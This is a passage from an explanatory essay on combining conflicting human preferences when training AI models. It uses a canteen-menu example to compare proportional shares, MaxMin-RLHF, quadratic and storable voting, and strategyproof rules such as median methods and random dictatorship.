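
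Adding up the groups' scores would still require a figure for their intensity, but some ways of combining the groups protect a minority without one. The simplest gives each group a share of the menus equal to its share of the people, so the canteen would serve A about five weeks a year. The advocates would get those five weeks whether they preferred A by 8 units or by 0.1.

MaxMin-RLHF, a method proposed in 2024, instead tries to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. It fits a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average scores. Unlike under majority rule, a group's size doesn't matter.

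This seems to favour the advocates, but whether it does depends on where each group's scale starts. Bradley-Terry choices show only the difference in value between two menus, so the developer has to decide what counts as zero. Suppose the language model can mix the two menus freely and there is no penalty for drifting from the original model.

| What counts as zero for each group | How often the model writes A | Weeks per year |
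|---|---|---|
| The menu the group likes less | 6% | 3 |
| Halfway between the two menus | 50% | 26 |
| The menu the group likes more | 94% | 49 |

In the first row, the advocates gain so much from each animal-friendly menu that three a year make them as well off as their colleagues. If they cared ten times as much, they would get that menu less than 1% of the time, so intensity counts against them. In the last row, they lose so much from each ordinary menu that they almost never get one. With zero halfway between the menus, the model chooses each menu half the time, however much either group cares. People's choices can't show which row is right.

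An even split gives ten people in a hundred more than their proportional share, and any other group could claim the same treatment. Ten colleagues who insist on meat at every meal could ask for their own model, and so could one person who hates coriander. Before a developer can protect minorities this way, someone has to decide which differences define a group.

Bachmann and colleagues argue that people who never label anything should also have a say in which labels developers collect and how developers combine conflicting ones. They want a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to settle how much weight each group gets. This is reasonable, because the form of the labels can decide what the canteen serves. But if the council votes by majority, the ninety could outvote the advocates there too.

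## What would quadratic voting do?

A council that sets weights for an AI system could give its members credits to spend instead of one vote each. Under quadratic voting, casting v votes on a question costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and eight cost 64. Members can spread their credits over many questions or spend heavily on one, and the side with more votes wins each question. *Voting Squared* (2015), an article by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, proposes quadratic voting as a cure for the tyranny of the majority. It argues that older cures, such as supermajority rules and rights protected by judges, "badly misfire" by creating gridlock or corruption.

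### Why the price is a square

An advocate deciding how many votes to buy compares what one more vote would cost her with what it might gain her. When she already has v votes, each further sliver of a vote costs her credits at a rate of about 2v. The benefit is her utility gap multiplied by the chance that the extra vote changes the result. She keeps buying until the two are equal, which gives

v = g × p / (2c),

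where g is her utility gap, p is the chance that one more vote decides the question, and c is what a credit is worth to her. If p and c are the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care.

Suppose credits are worth just enough that everyone buys one vote per unit of utility at stake. Each advocate casts 8 votes for 64 credits, and each of the other ninety casts half a vote for a quarter of a credit. Response A, the animal-friendly menu, wins by 80 votes to 45, as it does when we add up utilities. Together the advocates spend 640 credits to the majority's 22.5, about 28 times as many, for less than twice as many votes.

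A flat price per vote wouldn't work, because purchases would show only whether each person cared enough to buy a vote at all. Each extra vote would cost the same as the last and have the same chance of mattering, so anyone who found the first vote worth buying would buy as many as she could afford. With 25 credits each, at one credit per vote, the advocates would buy 250 votes. The ninety would buy either no votes or 2,250, depending on whether half a unit was enough to justify the price.

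Other prices that rise with each vote do record intensity, but they distort it.

| Cost of v votes | Votes a person buys | Colleagues one advocate offsets | Winner in the running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| v to the power 1.5 | In proportion to the gap squared | 256 | A |
| v squared | In proportion to the gap | 16 | A |
| v cubed | In proportion to the square root of the gap | 4 | B |
| A price that rises extremely steeply | Almost the same for everyone | About 1 | B |

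The price in the first row leads to the right menu here but gives the advocates too much weight. Under that price, a single advocate would outvote 99 colleagues, even though they would lose 49.5 units in total and she would gain only 8. The price in the third row underweights the advocates about as much as a Bradley-Terry reward model does.

### What a tight budget does

An advocate needs 64 credits to buy 8 votes. If everyone has 25 credits, she can buy only 5, while her colleagues still spend a quarter of a credit each and save the rest for something else, so A wins by only 50 to 45. With 16 credits she can buy 4 votes, and response B, the usual menu, wins by 45 to 40. The result changes at 20.25 credits, which buy 4.5 votes.

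Once the advocates reach the limit, caring more doesn't give them more votes. An advocate with a gap of 80 and a budget of 25 credits also casts 5 votes. This resembles saturation in a reward model, except that whoever sets the budget can choose where the saturation begins.

### When is the result efficient?

The formula above assumes that everyone has the same chance of casting a decisive vote. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, show that this is only approximately true, but that the error hardly matters in a large enough group.

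In Lalley and Weyl's model, a group chooses between two options and each person pays for votes in money. Each person knows what the result is worth to her but not to anyone else. These values are independent draws from a smooth distribution between two limits, and everyone knows the distribution. Each person also correctly works out her chance of being decisive, given how others will vote. Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency on a scale from 0, when the rule always picks the option with the higher total value, to 1, when it always picks the other. They prove that inefficiency approaches zero as the group grows.

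The proof has two cases. If the two options are equally good on average, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their values. Each person buys fewer votes as the group grows, about a tenth as many in a group 10,000 times as large. Lalley and Weyl conjecture that in this case inefficiency roughly halves each time the group doubles in size.

In the other case, one option is better on average. The side that expects to win buys few votes, because another vote will probably change nothing. But if it bought too few, one person on the losing side could profitably overturn the result alone. In equilibrium, the expected winners therefore buy just enough votes to deter everyone except a person whose value is very close to the most extreme possible. Such a person buys enough votes to flip the result. The chance that a group contains one is inversely proportional to the group's size, so this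 almost never happens in large groups.

The canteen doesn't fit this model very well. A hundred people may be too few, and their values are all either 8 or −0.5 instead of spread over a smooth range. Extremists are unlikely to be a problem here, though. To overturn A's 35-vote lead single-handedly, one of the ninety would have to buy more than 35 extra votes and spend over 1,200 credits to gain half a unit.

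A bigger worry is that real people may not judge their influence in anything like this way. Voters in ordinary elections don't calculate the chance that an extra vote will matter. If the advocates think that chance is half as large as their colleagues do, they buy 4 votes each instead of 8 and lose by 45 to 40. A wins only if the advocates' estimate is more than 0.5625 times their colleagues' estimate.

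The theory of quadratic voting mostly assumes that everyone votes. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) argue in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that people in large elections must have reasons for voting other than the chance of deciding the result, and that these reasons may also affect how many votes they buy. Someone who votes out of duty, for example, might feel a duty to buy three votes. They think social and psychological forces will determine most of what happens, and expect to see few of the features that the theory predicts for perfectly rational voters.

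This seems right about national elections, but it is less damaging for a panel of a few hundred people whom a developer pays to take part, since they all vote and each has a better chance of affecting the result. Even on such a panel, the case for quadratic voting depends on how people actually spend their credits, which experiments can test better than a theorem can.

### Dollars or equal credits

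In Lalley and Weyl's result, voters buy votes with money, so "efficient" means that the winning side is willing to pay more in total than the losing side. This brings back the problem that rich people can pay more for a preference of the same strength. Most practical versions avoid this by giving everyone the same number of credits, which can only be used for voting.

That change alters what the votes measure. If credits have no other use, people spend all of them, and what they spend on the menu depends on what else is on the ballot. Suppose all the questions are equally likely to be close. With a budget of 100 credits, a person's best choice is to cast

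10 × (her gap on the menu) / √(the sum of her squared gaps on all questions)

votes on the menu. The 10 is the square root of the budget. So votes show how much the menu matters to her relative to everything else on the ballot, and a person who feels strongly about everything has no more influence than someone who feels mildly about everything.

The running case can now go either way, although nobody's feelings about the menu change.

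| What else is on the ballot | Votes per advocate on the menu | Votes per colleague on the menu | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, which matters by 5 units to colleagues and not at all to advocates | 10.0 | 1.00 | 100 | 90 | A |
| Parking, which matters by 5 units to everyone | 8.5 | 1.00 | 85 | 90 | B |
| Parking, which matters by 5 units to advocates and 10 to colleagues | 8.5 | 0.50 | 85 | 45 | A |
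| Nineteen other questions, each worth 0.5 to colleagues; advocates care by 0.5 about four of them | 9.9 | 2.24 | 99 | 201 | B |

In the first two rows, advocates win if they care only about hens and lose if they also care about parking. Equal credits therefore favour single-issue campaigners over people with a wide range of concerns. You could defend this as fair because single-issue advocates give up all their influence over parking, but how badly a cage affects an animal doesn't depend on what else its advocates care about.

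The last row shows the office with twenty questions from the discussion of normalisation. B wins by the same ratio as it did there because, when people's gaps on yes-or-no questions simply add up, equal credits rescale everyone exactly as normalising by variance does.

Even if each advocate spends her whole budget on the menu, A wins only if each colleague spends less than 1/81 of hers on it. Each advocate then casts more than nine times as many votes as a colleague, which outweighs the colleagues' nine-to-one majority. Ten people in a hundred can therefore win with equal credits, but only if almost everyone else prefers to spend their credits on other issues.

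### What happens when people spend credits?

In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) compared quadratic voting with a Likert scale, the ordinary opinion scale that runs from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". In February 2016, they asked registered American voters about ten proposals, including gun checks, abortion and the minimum wage. They randomly assigned 1,095 people to use the scale, 1,048 to spend 100 credits on votes for or against the proposals, and 1,055 to do both, starting with the scale.

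People took the credits seriously. They spent about 132 seconds voting with them, compared with 102 on the scale, and made about five revisions instead of one. On the scale, people could claim to feel strongly about everything, and some nearly did. In the group that used both methods, 13.1% gave the strongest possible answer on at least eight of the ten proposals. When votes used up credits, only 7.2% of the same people cast three or more votes on that many proposals.

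Quarfoot and colleagues also asked which issues people wanted information about so that they could take action. Strong supporters were about equally likely to ask for it under either method, at 42.3% on the scale and 42.8% with credits. Credits distinguished better among strong supporters, since those who bought four or more votes in favour were more likely to ask than those who bought three. This is some evidence that votes track intensity, though ticking a box takes almost no effort.

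There are reasons to be a little careful with this study. Weyl co-founded the company that designed the survey. People also rated the experience of using credits slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5 for the scale, and some complained that they couldn't express how they really felt.

Surprisingly few people in the survey, which sold only whole votes, cast zero votes on a proposal. This is the most awkward result for the canteen. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that people with a credit or two left over spent them on questions where they had meant to stay neutral. If each of the ninety used a spare credit to buy one vote for the usual menu, B would get 90 votes and beat the advocates' 80. Quarfoot and colleagues suggest that selling fractions of votes or letting people save credits for later might fix this.

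A stronger test of whether votes measure how much people care is whether those who buy more votes later give up something real. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) ran such a test in *Who cares?*, with 3,551 Americans in October 2018. They randomly gave each person a Likert scale, the same scale plus a question about how important the issue was to them, or 100 credits to spend on votes across ten issues.

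Everyone then had a chance to win $100 and could promise part of it to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them returned for further tasks, such as writing to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. If a method measures intensity well, people who give stronger answers under it should donate more and write more.

All three methods passed to some extent, but the credits did best. They separated people who donated more from people who donated less significantly better than the plain scale did. On the four later outcomes, the relationship between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong with credits as with the plain scale. Adding the importance question to the scale strengthened the relationship by at most half, and none of those gains was statistically significant. But in the smaller second wave, the difference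 between the credits and the scale with the importance question could also have been due to chance.

The donations are a reasonable sign of caring, because people didn't know when they chose that the money wouldn't be passed on. The researchers discovered only later that rules on research money prevented this, and the winners received the full $100. About 6% of those given credits dropped out, compared with 1% of the rest, but dropping out didn't depend on party or ideology.

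The study shows that people who cast more votes tend to care more. An AI developer who wanted to add up the votes would also need to know that an advocate who casts 8 votes cares 16 times as much as a colleague who casts half a vote. Cavaillé and colleagues don't claim this, and they question whether two people who each buy three votes care equally. A budget can be too tight for one person and too loose for another, and a different list of issues could change the votes on each issue. They also don't know how much the quadratic price contributes to the link between votes and caring, since having to consider ten issues together might explain most of it.

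Advocates might also be reluctant to spend as many credits as the running case assumes. Each advocate there casts eight votes, whereas few respondents cast more than seven on any issue.

### Would minorities win more often?

Surveys like these don't show what would happen to election results. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, studied this using four propositions that campaigners were preparing for California's 2016 ballot, on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. They asked 647 Californians how they would vote on each proposition, and had them divide 100 points among the four according to how important each was to them. They then used the points to measure total utility and judged the results by it.

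One group then used a simplified form of quadratic voting. Each person could choose four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5, or one worth 2, and could use only one vote per proposition. Choosing fewer votes made each one stronger but reduced their total weight. To give people a reason to care about the result, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

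None of the four results changed. The immigration proposition came closest, failing by 136 people to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. But four results are little evidence, so Casella and Sanchez redrew electorates at random from their sample 10,000 times and recounted the votes under several assumptions about how people would vote.

On average, a minority won at least one proposition in 30% of these simulated elections. Quadratic voting achieved 98% of the largest possible gain in utility over deciding each proposition by coin toss. Majority rule achieved 94%, which left little room for improvement, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

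Among the simulated elections in which a minority won something, 31% had lower total utility than majority rule would have produced. The figure was 36% when Casella and Sanchez used the votes that people had actually chosen. One reason is that 40% of people chose the single strongest vote, when only 24% should have, judging by their own points. People seem to concentrate their votes too much, which would help animal advocates if their colleagues all concentrated on other questions.

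This simplified version would rarely help a group as small as the advocates. Their strongest votes would give A a total of 20, so A could win only if fewer than 20 of their ninety colleagues cast even an ordinary vote for B. The experiment is better evidence about minorities that are nearly half the electorate than about minorities of one in ten.

We don't know how many credits people would spend on hens, because none of the ten proposals in Quarfoot and colleagues' survey, the ten issues in Cavaillé and colleagues' survey or the four California propositions concerned animals.

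Some political groups have used quadratic voting to set their own priorities. In April 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to choose among 107 possible bills. Each member had 100 tokens, and nobody spent them all on one bill. A bill on equal pay came first with 60 votes. Judges at a government-run hackathon in Taiwan have used quadratic voting to pick projects. Members of the German party Volt have used it to rank topics for their manifesto, and the city council of Gramado in Brazil has used it to set priorities for the year. These trials show that people can use the system, but nobody ran the same decisions under another rule for comparison. Ranking a long list of things your own party mostly likes is also easier than settling a conflict.

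### Storable votes

Casella and Sanchez tested storable votes in their other group. Under this rule, people get a stock of votes to distribute over several questions, and each vote counts in full however many they put on one question. In the version tested, each person had one ordinary vote on every proposition and one bonus vote to add to any of them.

In the storable-votes sample, storable votes captured 85% of the available gain, compared with 71% for majority rule. Because the two groups differed by chance, pooling them gives a fairer comparison. In the pooled sample, minorities won something in 34% of simulated elections under quadratic voting and 18% under storable votes. Quadratic voting captured 97% of the available gain, storable votes 94%, and majority rule 89%. When minorities won, they lowered total utility 13% of the time under quadratic voting and 14% under storable votes.

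The advocates could not win with a single bonus vote each. They would cast two votes each on the menu, for a total of 20, while the ninety would cast at least 90. A group can win this way only if it makes up more than a third of the voters.

The result would be different if the office used storable votes, giving everyone twenty votes to divide freely among its twenty questions. The advocates could put all of theirs on the menu, for a total of 200. If the ninety spread theirs evenly, they would cast 90 votes for B and lose. With twenty quadratic credits each, the advocates could cast only about 45 votes in total and would lose to the same 90. Storable votes can therefore help an intense minority more than quadratic voting does, but they also let a minority win when it cares only slightly more about one question than about the rest, since even a small difference is a reason to put every vote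 on that question.

Storable votes are easier to understand, and they seem to work well even when people don't use perfect strategies. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that people in laboratory elections cast more votes when they cared more but didn't follow the strategies that theory recommends. The elections still produced nearly as much total benefit as the theory predicted.

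### Is it wrong to buy influence?

Many people dislike vote buying, and a quadratic price doesn't remove that objection if voters pay in money. You could try to correct for wealth by charging rich people more, but setting the right price requires an ethical judgment about how much each person's gains should count, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

Equal credits avoid the most obvious unfairness and have met much less opposition. They still rest on an ethical judgment that people deserve equal total influence over whatever is on the ballot. They also still let people trade influence over one issue for influence over another. An advocate who spends 64 of her 100 credits on the lunch menu has 36 left, enough for six votes on parking instead of ten.

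*Impartiality and democracy* observes that philosophers have mostly argued about selling votes for money and have said little about voting credits, including those used in quadratic and storable voting. Its own objection is that if voters ought to be impartial and choose what is best for everyone, it is odd to give someone more say over the menu because she gave up her say over parking. Her view about parking might have been the better one, and other people have to live with the result.

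A defender can reply that voters who consider others may not distort the totals. Suppose everyone gives equal weight to her own utility and to the office average, a form of the public spirit that Flanigan et al. study. If credits are worth the same to everyone, each advocate would cast 4.175 votes for A instead of 8, and each colleague would cast 0.075 for B. A would win by 41.75 to 6.75. The lead is still 35 votes, because averaging each person's utility with the office average leaves the total unchanged. Majority rule would still pick B, since all ninety colleagues would still slightly prefer it.

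This works only if everyone is considerate. If the advocates consider the whole office while their colleagues consider only their own lunches, B wins by 45 votes to 41.75. Quadratic voting then puts the more considerate side at a disadvantage, which seems a good reason to worry about using it to settle moral questions.

If the advocates vote on the hens' behalf instead, the weight of the hens' interests depends on how many people represent them, because quadratic voting gives the representatives no way to coordinate. Suppose the hens gain 30 units from A, and each of the ten advocates votes as their honest representative. If each advocate casts 30 votes, the hens get 300, ten times what they have at stake. If the advocates split the 30 votes and cast three each, the hens lose to the majority's 45.

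### When some voters know more

Lalley and Weyl assume that each person knows what each option is worth to her and has nothing to learn from anybody else. This is plausible for whether you like bean stew, but less so for whether a particular farm treats its hens well.

Suppose there is only an even chance that the eggs on menu A come from better-treated hens, and that each advocate gains 8 units if they do and nothing if they don't. An advocate who knows the odds should cast 4 votes. The ten advocates then cast 40 votes in total and lose. If they wrongly feel certain that the hens are better treated, they cast 80 and win. Quadratic voting therefore gives more influence to people who feel certain, whether or not their certainty is justified.

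On the other hand, people who know that they know little can buy few votes, whereas under majority rule they can only cast a full vote or abstain. Judging by the extra revisions in Quarfoot and colleagues' survey, buying votes also makes people think harder. Voters can't work out how a farm keeps its hens by thinking harder, though, so a developer would still need to give them the facts first.

### What would an AI version need?

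Quadratic voting needs a list of issues, a budget for each person and a way to identify voters. Ordinary RLHF has none of these, so a rater can judge an answer about hens without losing any influence over an answer about poetry.

A developer could give each rater 100 credits to spend over a batch of comparisons. Suppose one comparison concerns the canteen menu, and the advocates spend all their credits on it while their colleagues spread theirs evenly across the batch. With 50 comparisons in the batch, each colleague casts 1.41 votes on the menu, and B wins by 127 to 100. With 100 comparisons, each colleague casts one vote, and A wins by 100 to 90. The advocates win only if the batch contains more than 81 comparisons, and a developer would probably choose its size for unrelated reasons, such as how soon raters get tired.

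If the batch contains several questions about animals, the advocates have to divide their credits among them. With two such questions in a batch of 100, each advocate can cast about 7 votes on each, and the ninety win both by 90 votes to 71. A developer could therefore weaken the advocates by asking about animals more often, perhaps with good intentions.

Voting on general rules looks more promising. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 exercise could agree with as many proposed rules as they liked, so a rule that a few people cared about intensely looked the same as one they barely liked. With credits, an advocate could spend 64 on a rule about considering farmed animals and none on rules about the tone of poems. Bachmann and colleagues note that the 2023 process offered no formal guarantees and didn't draw on established results in social choice theory. They treat choosing a constitution as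 a multi-winner election, in which the candidates are values and the winners form the constitution.

In a multi-winner election, unlike a contest between A and B, the proposed rules might compete for a limited number of places, which go to those with the most votes. The advocates' rule might face almost no opposition, because most people say they favour treating animals well, but its 80 votes could still lose to the 200 for a rule about honesty that a hundred people each gave two votes. Somebody also has to decide which rules go on the ballot, how many can win and who may vote. Conitzer and colleagues ask who has input into a constitution and how to construct it, and giving voters credits doesn't settle either question.

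The developer would have to identify participants, because anyone with two accounts would have two budgets. This is feasible for a panel of a few thousand people but much harder for the users of a popular chatbot.

Finally, the developer has to use the votes to train the model. It could use them as labels in Whitfill and Slocum's method, in place of the amounts people would pay. But Halpern and colleagues warn that a language model may not combine preferences well even if the reward model used to train it does.

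No developer is widely known to have tried quadratic voting with the people who shape its models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of links between AI and the technology behind cryptocurrencies, finds clear evidence that major AI companies have explored democratic ways to govern alignment, but little sign that they have meaningfully adopted them. Its examples include the 2023 exercise and OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI*, which funded experiments in collective decision-making about how models should behave.

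A cheap first step would be to repeat Cavaillé and colleagues' experiment with a question about caged hens among the ten issues and an animal charity among the groups people could support. The donations would help show whether people who buy eight votes for hens care much more than people who buy one, or just had credits to spare.

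## Who gains by exaggerating, and can a rule prevent it?

Suppose the office asks everyone to rate how strongly they prefer their menu, from 0 to 10, and serves the menu with the higher total. If everyone answers honestly, response A, the animal-friendly menu, wins by 80 to 45. But if each of the ninety who prefer response B, the usual menu, says 0.9 instead of 0.5, B wins by 81 to 80. Few people know whether their liking for omelettes is a 0.5 or a 0.9, so many of them might exaggerate this much without noticing.

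The advocates can exaggerate too, but if all ten say 10, they add only 20 to A's total, while the ninety could add 855 to B's by doing the same. B wins if just four of the ninety claim a 10 while the advocates stay honest, or if six do while the advocates also claim a 10. If everyone claims the maximum, B wins by 900 to 100, which is majority rule with every vote multiplied by ten.

A different formula for the ratings wouldn't solve this. Suppose a rule picks menu A when one colleague says she prefers menu B by 0.5, but picks B when she says 0.9. If her true preference is 0.5, she does better by saying 0.9. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences, so a strategyproof rule for two menus has to treat every strength of preference for B alike, and likewise for A. Picking the menu partly by chance doesn't help, because people would report whatever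 strength made their favourite most likely to win.

This argument assumes that people give up nothing by making a strong claim. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes the same contrast between the "free" votes of a rating scale and the votes people have to buy under quadratic voting. A developer who wants to use intensity therefore has to trust what people report, make them give something up for strong claims, or get the information from somewhere else.

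### Exaggerating without giving a number

Raters who only compare responses never state how much they care, but they can still exaggerate. An honest advocate already picks A almost every time, so she has almost no room to exaggerate. The other ninety raters have more room because they often pick A by mistake. If they all stop picking it, A's share of the comparisons falls from 44% to 10%.

B's lead in the reward model then grows from 0.24 to 2.2. With a tilt strength of 10 and an even split before training, the trained model would write the animal-friendly menu about three times in ten billion, instead of 8% of the time. Exaggeration can also change the winner. If the ninety leaned towards B by only 0.1, A would win 52.7% of comparisons if everyone answered honestly, but six colleagues who always picked B would be enough to reverse that.

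It's hard to call this cheating, because all ninety do prefer B. A colleague who always picks B reports the direction of her preference more accurately than one who sometimes picks A by mistake. If the developer pays bonuses for consistent work, she would also earn more by always picking B.

When there are more than two responses, raters can also help their favourite by misreporting on pairs that don't include it. The third menu from earlier, which keeps the usual dishes but uses eggs from better-treated hens, gets the highest score when everyone is honest, though the ninety slightly prefer B. Answering honestly, the ninety would pick the third menu over A about 60 times in 100. If they pick it only 54 times, B takes first place, even though no answers about B have changed. This works because a response's Borda score depends on how it does against every rival. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues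 (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that this can give annotators a reason to misreport.

### Answering more often

The advocates can't pick A more consistently, but they can compare the menus more often. If each advocate supplies about 2.2 times as many comparisons as a colleague, A ties with B, and the advocates provide about one label in five. If the ninety always pick B, each advocate needs to supply nine times as many comparisons as a colleague to produce a tie.

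A developer can accidentally produce the same imbalance through its choice of raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". A panel with twenty advocates among a hundred raters would favour A without anyone exaggerating. Voluntary feedback could tilt the same way if people with mild preferences don't bother to give any.

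The chatbot Tay is a documented case of users steering a system that learned from whoever chose to talk to it. Its failure is weaker evidence about models trained on comparisons from paid raters, because the developer selects those raters and controls their workload.

A developer can stop people from gaining influence by supplying more labels if it gives each person's labels the same total weight. In the running case, this brings A's share back to 44%. The fix works only if the developer knows which labels came from the same person, and it doesn't address colleagues who never pick A.

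### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Majority rule is strategyproof when there are only two menus. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that this doesn't extend to longer lists. If a voting rule can pick any of at least three options, doesn't use chance, and lets voters rank the options in any order, then either a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, or the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

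Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. As Kleine Buening and colleagues state it, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a lottery over dictatorships and rules that each choose between two fixed options.

The theorem proves that manipulation is sometimes possible, but it may still be rare or difficult. To help B by marking down the third menu, the ninety would need to know that it was their main rival. Raters who see one pair at a time may not know this. Exaggerating on a rating scale is more of a worry because it requires no knowledge of other people's views.

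### How much harm can one rater do?

Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters who misreport their preferences to change the final model. In their setting, a person's preference for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and a strategic rater answers as if she had different weights. Suppose one rater cares only about taste and another only about hens. One menu scores 1/2 on both, and another scores 3/4 on taste and 0 on hens. If both raters are honest, the first menu wins with a total of 1 against 3/4.

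The rater who cares about taste can get the tastier menu by pretending to dislike hen welfare as much as she likes good food, which lowers the first menu's total to 1/2. A similar example shows that raters can also gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

One strategic rater can do far more damage than this. Suppose a menu is almost worthless to everybody and is printed on green paper, which nobody cares about. If a rater who gains a tiny amount from that menu claims to care enormously about green paper, a method that adds up preferences will choose it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in such cases one liar can reduce total welfare from close to the maximum to almost nothing.

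This is an unusual worst case in which one rater can claim to care as much as all the others actually do combined. A lower cap on claims would limit the damage, but a cap much below 8 would also hide most of how strongly the advocates feel.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible total value. For example, suppose a hundred people each have a different favourite dish, worth 1 unit to them, and all share the same second choice, worth almost 1. Every other dish is worth almost nothing to them. Serving the shared second choice gives the group nearly 100 units. Letting one person decide is strategyproof, but it gives the group only about 1.

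This result holds only when the list of dishes is long. With only two menus, majority rule is strategyproof and still gives our office 45 of the 80 units it could have had.

### Taking the median

To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on the median, the middle value when you line up everyone's numbers. It works in three steps:

- It estimates each labeller's weights from her own comparisons, with a margin of error.
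- For each feature, it takes the median weight across labellers.
- It picks the model that does best under the most pessimistic weights that the margins of error allow.

Using medians discourages exaggeration because raising a number that is already above the median doesn't change the median. The method is only approximately strategyproof, since errors in estimating a person's weights can still give her a reason to misreport. The limit on her gain halves when everyone makes four times as many comparisons.

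The guarantee holds only if people's preferences are weighted sums of known features, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the comparisons cover everything the AI might learn to do. The developer must also be able to adjust each feature independently of the others. Real options don't allow this, since better treatment for hens usually makes eggs more expensive.

Kleine Buening and colleagues find that the method approaches the highest possible total welfare when there are enough raters and comparisons. But their proof relies on the median being close to the average in a large group. That holds when preferences are spread evenly on both sides of the average, which isn't the case in the office, where the average preference is 0.35 units in A's favour and the median is 0.5 units in B's. Hiring more raters in the same proportions wouldn't bring the two closer. So when a minority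 has intense preferences, the median gives the same answer as majority rule, for much the same reason.

Developers can also train a rule to resist lies instead of proving that it does. An and Du describe auction rules trained with a penalty for "regret", the most a bidder could have gained by lying. To calculate the penalty, the developer has to search for profitable lies, and a weak search can make a rule look resistant to lies when it isn't.

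### Rules that count only directions

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) looks for strategyproof rules by working with a model's effects on people instead of its parameters. It measures how much better or worse off each person is than they would be under a model that answers at random. For each question, this depends on how far the model leans from an even split between the answers and how much the person cares which one it gives.

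In the canteen, if the model writes A with probability s, each advocate gets 8(s − 1/2) and each colleague gets −0.5(s − 1/2). The total is 35(s − 1/2).

| How the model answers | How often it writes A | Each advocate | Each colleague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 100% | +4.0 | −0.25 | +17.5 |
| Pooled RLHF | 44% | −0.5 | +0.03 | −2.1 |
| Random dictatorship | 10% | −3.2 | +0.20 | −14.0 |
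| Majority rule | 0% | −4.0 | +0.25 | −17.5 |

A random dictatorship picks one person at random and does whatever that person prefers. The developer can pick a new person for every question, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match the average effect, or come arbitrarily close to it, by varying its answers. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's stated preference matters only if they are picked, and then they want it to be their true preference.

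Random dictatorship belongs to a larger family of rules that depend only on which answer each person prefers on each question. Under these rules, more votes for an answer never make it less likely to be chosen, and an answer that everyone prefers is always chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all these rules are strategyproof. They don't claim to have found every strategyproof rule, and finding them all is a long-standing open problem.

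Some rules in this family would help the advocates. Six advocates in a hundred are enough to give A the higher total utility, so a developer could decide in advance that the animal-friendly answer wins if it gets at least six votes. Nobody could gain by voting dishonestly, and A would win in the running case.

Information about intensity would have to come from elsewhere, such as auctions like the one for hens. But A would win under the same rule even if these particular advocates barely cared, and somebody would have to decide which answers count as animal-friendly. People might also start exaggerating in the auctions once they knew how the results would be used.

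### Why pooled feedback rewards exaggeration

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that pooled RLHF has the same average effect as drawing a random rater for each question and following one of her answers, even if it is a mistake. The result assumes that the training questions match the ones people later ask and the developer uses the fitted probabilities unchanged. A higher tilt strength would push the model further towards whichever answer is ahead.

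If raters never made mistakes, only the direction of their preferences would matter and pooled RLHF would be strategyproof. When raters do make mistakes, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater always gains by acting as if she cared more, however much she is already exaggerating. So the same mistakes that show how little the ninety care also give them a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

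A person who exaggerates gains very little. If one colleague stops picking A, the model writes A about 0.38 percentage points less often. She gains about 0.002 units, while the ten advocates lose about 0.3 in total, or 160 times as much. She might not bother to exaggerate for so little, but a careful colleague who picks the menu she prefers every time has the same effect without trying to.

### How much do these rules lose in practice?

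In the worst case, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, this happens when a small group has a very strong preference and the overwhelming majority has a weak opposing one, as in the canteen case. They report that this pattern did not generally arise in four sets of real choices.

| What people chose between | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
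|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Groups of characters in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides, averaged over questions. In these data, larger margins go with smaller losses. The canteen is an exception, because its margin is 0.80 but random dictatorship leaves the office worse off than tossing a coin.

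The four datasets are only mildly reassuring about animals. None concerned farming, though the characters in the trolley problems included dogs and cats. Wojtowicz and colleagues described each language model response by 15 features, so a minority that cared intensely about hens could show up only if one of those features captured that concern. They also estimated how much people care from their choices, which hardly distinguish a gap of 4 from a gap of 8.

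The trolley figure is the least reliable. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the estimated preferences on choices they had held back, the estimates predicted only 60% of them correctly in a sample of 200 people. Even so, losing between a sixth and two-fifths of the available welfare is a large sacrifice to get honest reports.

### Putting a floor under everyone

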